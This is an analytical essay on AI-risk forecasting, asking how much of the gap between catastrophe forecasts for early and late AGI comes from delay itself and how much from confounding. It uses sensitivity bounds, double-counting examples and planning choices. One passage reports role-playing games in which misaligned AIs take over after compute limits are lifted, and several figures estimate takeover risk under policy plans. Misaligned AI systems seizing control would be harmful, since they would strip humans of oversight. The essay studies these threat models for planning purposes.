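Naming the delay requires only three answers from one person. Let *a* be the risk if AGI arrives in 2029 and *b* the risk if it arrives in 2040. Let *c* be the risk if AGI was going to arrive in 2029 but an earthquake at the chip factories moved it to 2040. Then

*a* − *b* = (*a* − *c*) + (*c* − *b*).

The first bracket is the effect of that delay in worlds where AGI would otherwise come early. The second bracket is the part of the forecast difference that comes from early and late worlds being different kinds of world, plus any difference between the earthquake and the usual reasons for a late date. If the earthquake only caused a delay, the three answers in the earlier example with easy and hard worlds would be 34.5%, 17.9% and 29.5%. The delay would then account for 5 points of the difference and the kind of world for 11.7.

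The calculation is only as good as the forecaster's estimate of *c*. The forecaster has to imagine the earthquake without also imagining that AGI was harder to build than people thought or that governments had become wiser. They also have to use the same definitions of AGI and catastrophe throughout.

No forecaster appears to have published such a set of answers. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt come closest, since both answered the 2022 poll and have since estimated the risk under particular plans. Tremlett (2026), in *AI 2040*, lists both of them and Lifland among the six people who wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*.

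In 2022, Kokotajlo's risk estimate was 90% if AGI arrived in 2025–2029 and 50% if it arrived in 2040–2059, a drop of about 1.8 points per year of delay. According to 80,000 Hours, he now puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if Plan A happens, and thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* explains that the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If we treat total catastrophe and loss of control as the same outcome, the risk falls by at least 35 points in ten years, about twice as fast as in his 2022 answers.

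That comparison doesn't show that each extra year changes the forecast by 3.5 points, because Plan A would change more than the timing. It would make laboratories publish their research and spread power across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) describes. It would also arrange for data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if the deal broke down, so that a new race wouldn't start with far more chips. Kokotajlo doubts that humans working alone could solve alignment even in a decade, and he is counting on a huge number of trustworthy AI systems to do much of the research in that time.

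The 15% is also a conditional forecast, an estimate of P(C | Plan A). Plan A gives its own plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. If it happened, we would learn that the American and Chinese governments were able to cooperate, which is good news, or perhaps that a terrible accident had frightened them into it. A campaigner wants to know P(C | do(Plan A)), which leaves out what we would learn from the plan happening.

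Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which allows about ten years, and 75% under Plan E, which has the least political support of his five plans. This 68-point gap is about three times the 23-point gap between his 2022 forecasts for early and late AGI, but time is again only part of the difference between the plans.

The AI Futures Project's role-playing exercises come a little closer to setting a delay from outside. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group has run about 100, most of which begin a few months before companies automate AI research. In about ten, the organisers instead told the players that the United States and China already wanted a deal like Plan A. These games went much better on average, but in roughly two of them governments limited computing power without making research transparent. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment research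 made little progress in several years. Then a new administration lifted the limits, companies raced to superintelligence and misaligned AIs took over.

Ten games played by people interested in AI risk are mainly evidence of what such people expect. Still, it is notable that the players could imagine several years of delay being almost worthless.

### How strong a common cause would have to be

Epidemiologists often know that two groups differ but can't list every reason why. They can still calculate how strong an unknown common cause would have to be to produce the whole difference by itself. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) traces this approach to the argument over smoking. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that genes might cause both smoking and lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues asked how strong such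 a genetic cause would need to be.

In one early study, smokers had 10.7 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. A gene that people either have or lack could explain this only if it were at least 10.7 times as common among smokers and also made lung cancer at least 10.7 times as likely. Links that strong seemed very implausible.

The same test works on forecasts, with an early date in place of smoking. The first Metaculus drop, from 50% to 28%, gives a ratio of 1.79. If the date has no effect, a common cause that is either present or absent must be at least 1.79 times as frequent in early worlds as in late ones, and make catastrophe at least 1.79 times as likely.

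Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, give a stricter condition, which also covers causes with many levels and several causes acting together. If RR is the ratio to be explained, at least one of the two links must be as strong as

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

If a common cause is to explain the whole Metaculus drop, and its two links are equally strong, it must be at least about three times as common in early worlds as in late ones and make catastrophe at least about three times as likely. For example, suppose a fact holds in every early world and in a third of late ones, and raises the risk from 17% to 50%. The average risk is then 50% in early worlds and 28% in late ones, even though the date has no effect on it. If one link is weaker, the other must be stronger, so a cause only twice as common in early worlds would have to make catastrophe more than eight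 times as likely.

Some candidates fail this test. On Davidson's odds, a takeoff of under a year has a 40% chance if AGI needs relatively little computation and a 25% chance if it needs much more. Let these two cases stand for early and late AGI. Such a takeoff is then 1.6 times as common in early worlds, which is below 1.79, so takeoff speed couldn't produce the whole drop even if every slower takeoff were perfectly safe. Now suppose that the most dangerous takeoff speed carries three times the risk of the safest. Ding and VanderWeele's bound on what takeoff speed could contribute is

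(1.6 × 3)/(1.6 + 3 − 1) = 1.33.

Dividing 1.79 by 1.33 leaves a ratio of at least 1.34 for the date and any other common causes to explain. (Davidson's beliefs needn't match those of the Metaculus forecasters, of course.)

However, several weak causes can together explain a difference that is too large for any one of them. For example, four independent facts might each be true in 80% of early worlds and 40% of late ones, and each make catastrophe 1.5 times as likely. If the risk is 13% when none of them holds, it averages 50% in early worlds and 27% in late ones. That is almost exactly the Metaculus drop, with no contribution from time. Four links of that strength don't seem far-fetched for AGI, so the bound can't show that the date has any effect on the risk. Smoking was a much easier case because the ratio to be explained was six times as large.

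A version for differences gives a quick check on a single cause. If the date has no effect and the cause is either present or absent, the forecast difference equals

(how much more common the cause is in early worlds) × (how much risk it adds).

The larger of these two gaps must be at least √0.22, or 47 points, to produce a 22-point difference. The condition is weaker if the cause has more than two levels. With easy, medium and hard worlds, for example, the larger gap need only be 33 points. The conditions for ratios don't weaken, so they are safer to use when nobody knows how many kinds of world there are.

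All these bounds assume that the two forecasts come from one consistent set of beliefs, which may not be true of a community average. They also leave out factors that both delay AGI and make the world more dangerous.

### Counting the same danger twice

People who estimate AI risk from separate premises can easily misuse a forecast difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 15% if AGI comes late, takeoff is slow and nobody is racing. An early arrival adds 8 percentage points because it leaves less time to prepare, a fast takeoff adds 10 and a race adds 5. The risk with all three is then 38%.

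Suppose also that fast takeoffs happen in 60% of early worlds and 30% of late ones, and that races happen in 90% of early worlds and 50% of late ones. A forecaster who knows only the date should then give 33.5% for early AGI and 20.5% for late AGI, a difference of 13 points. Lost time accounts for 8 of those points, and the other 5 come from fast takeoffs and races being more common in early worlds.

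Someone whose model already assumes a fast takeoff and a race should add only 8 points of the 13-point difference for the early date. Adding all 13 would bring their forecast to 43% and count the 5 points from the fast takeoff and race twice.

The mistake is larger when someone starts with the forecast for early AGI, which is 33.5%. Adding 10 points for a fast takeoff and 5 for a race gives 48.5%. But the 33.5% already includes a 60% chance of a fast takeoff and a 90% chance of a race. Becoming certain of both should add only 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.5 points, which brings the total back to 38%.

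Forethought gives three reasons for expecting more takeover risk on short timelines: less money and effort spent on prevention, less accumulated knowledge and faster takeoff. A reader who accepts that conclusion and then raises their risk estimate again because takeoff will be fast has counted the third reason twice. Supporters of a delay can make a similar mistake by counting the whole forecast difference as the benefit of delay and then adding the value of the extra safety research.

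### Which number a decision needs

| Decision | Number it needs |
|---|---|
| How worried to be on learning that AGI will arrive in 2029 | The risk given that date |
| Whether to prepare mainly for AGI in 2027 or in 2035 | The situation expected at each date, and how much the preparation would help there |
| Whether to support a research ban or a cap on chips | The effect of that ban or that cap |
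| Whether to extend an agreement by a year | The effect of one more year under that agreement |

If early AGI usually comes with a fast takeoff, someone preparing for early AGI should plan for a fast takeoff, whether or not the early date causes it. The cause would matter if they were trying to change the date, but they are only choosing which world to prepare for. If they removed the fast takeoff from the forecast to isolate the effect of time, they would prepare for a less likely world.

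Forethought's research note is about this kind of choice. It asks at which of its three dates, 2027, 2035 or 2045, effort does the most good. It calls the expected impact at each date "leverage" and leaves aside how likely each date is. For work on preventing an AI takeover,

leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

The second term matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator or a pandemic then ruins the future anyway. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated it by multiplying four probabilities: avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later mistakes such as fixing those values too soon. Taylor's results are 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and MacAskill's are 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply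 to 0.16, which doesn't change the order.)

Preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 by Taylor's estimates, and 54% more by MacAskill's. Lowering the risk by 1 point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet that condition. They should concentrate on the shorter timelines in a range of two to ten years, where the scarce resource is people who already know the subject.

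Funders are in a different position, because new organisations take time to set up and can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars at once. Forethought advises them to plan for dates closer to 2035. The effective altruism community, which pays for much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between two and six. A slower takeoff might also give funders a long period when AI systems can work as researchers and humans still control them. Funders could hire far more of these systems than human researchers.

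For work that would improve the future only if humanity keeps control, such as preventing coups, however, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for AGI arrival dates more than ten years away, such as 2045, because it considers humanity more likely to keep control if AGI arrives later.

The decision also has to account for how likely each date is. Suppose a researcher could lower the risk by 2 points in 2027 and 1 point in 2035. On Taylor's values, the leverage is 0.42 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, which favours the early date. If the researcher thinks 2035 is twice as likely, the later date has the higher weighted leverage, 0.54 to 0.42. People who can't decide between dates could follow Toby Ord, who argued in an interview with Wiblin for a portfolio of work that would hold up whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040.

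If risk is higher at one arrival date, there is more risk to remove, as Forethought notes, but that risk may also be harder to reduce, so the riskiest date isn't necessarily the best one to work on. To choose a date, researchers need a forecast of the world conditional on AGI arriving then, and an estimate of what their own work would change in that world.

Judging a delay is different because a delay changes the arrival date. McAleese's rule is that waiting another year makes sense if it lowers the risk from AI by more than it raises other existential risks. Suppose other existential risks grow by 1.5 points a year just before superintelligence, and a year's delay actually lowers AI risk by one point. Someone who used the first Metaculus slope of 2.9 points to estimate that reduction would support a delay that raises total risk. If the other risks grew by 0.8 points a year, someone who used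 Lifland's slope of 0.7 would reject a delay that lowers total risk.

Once an agreement like Plan A was in force, governments would need to know how much of its benefit comes from time in order to decide how long to keep it. They could face that decision every year, because Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. They don't need to know this when deciding whether to adopt such a plan, because they would be adopting the whole package.
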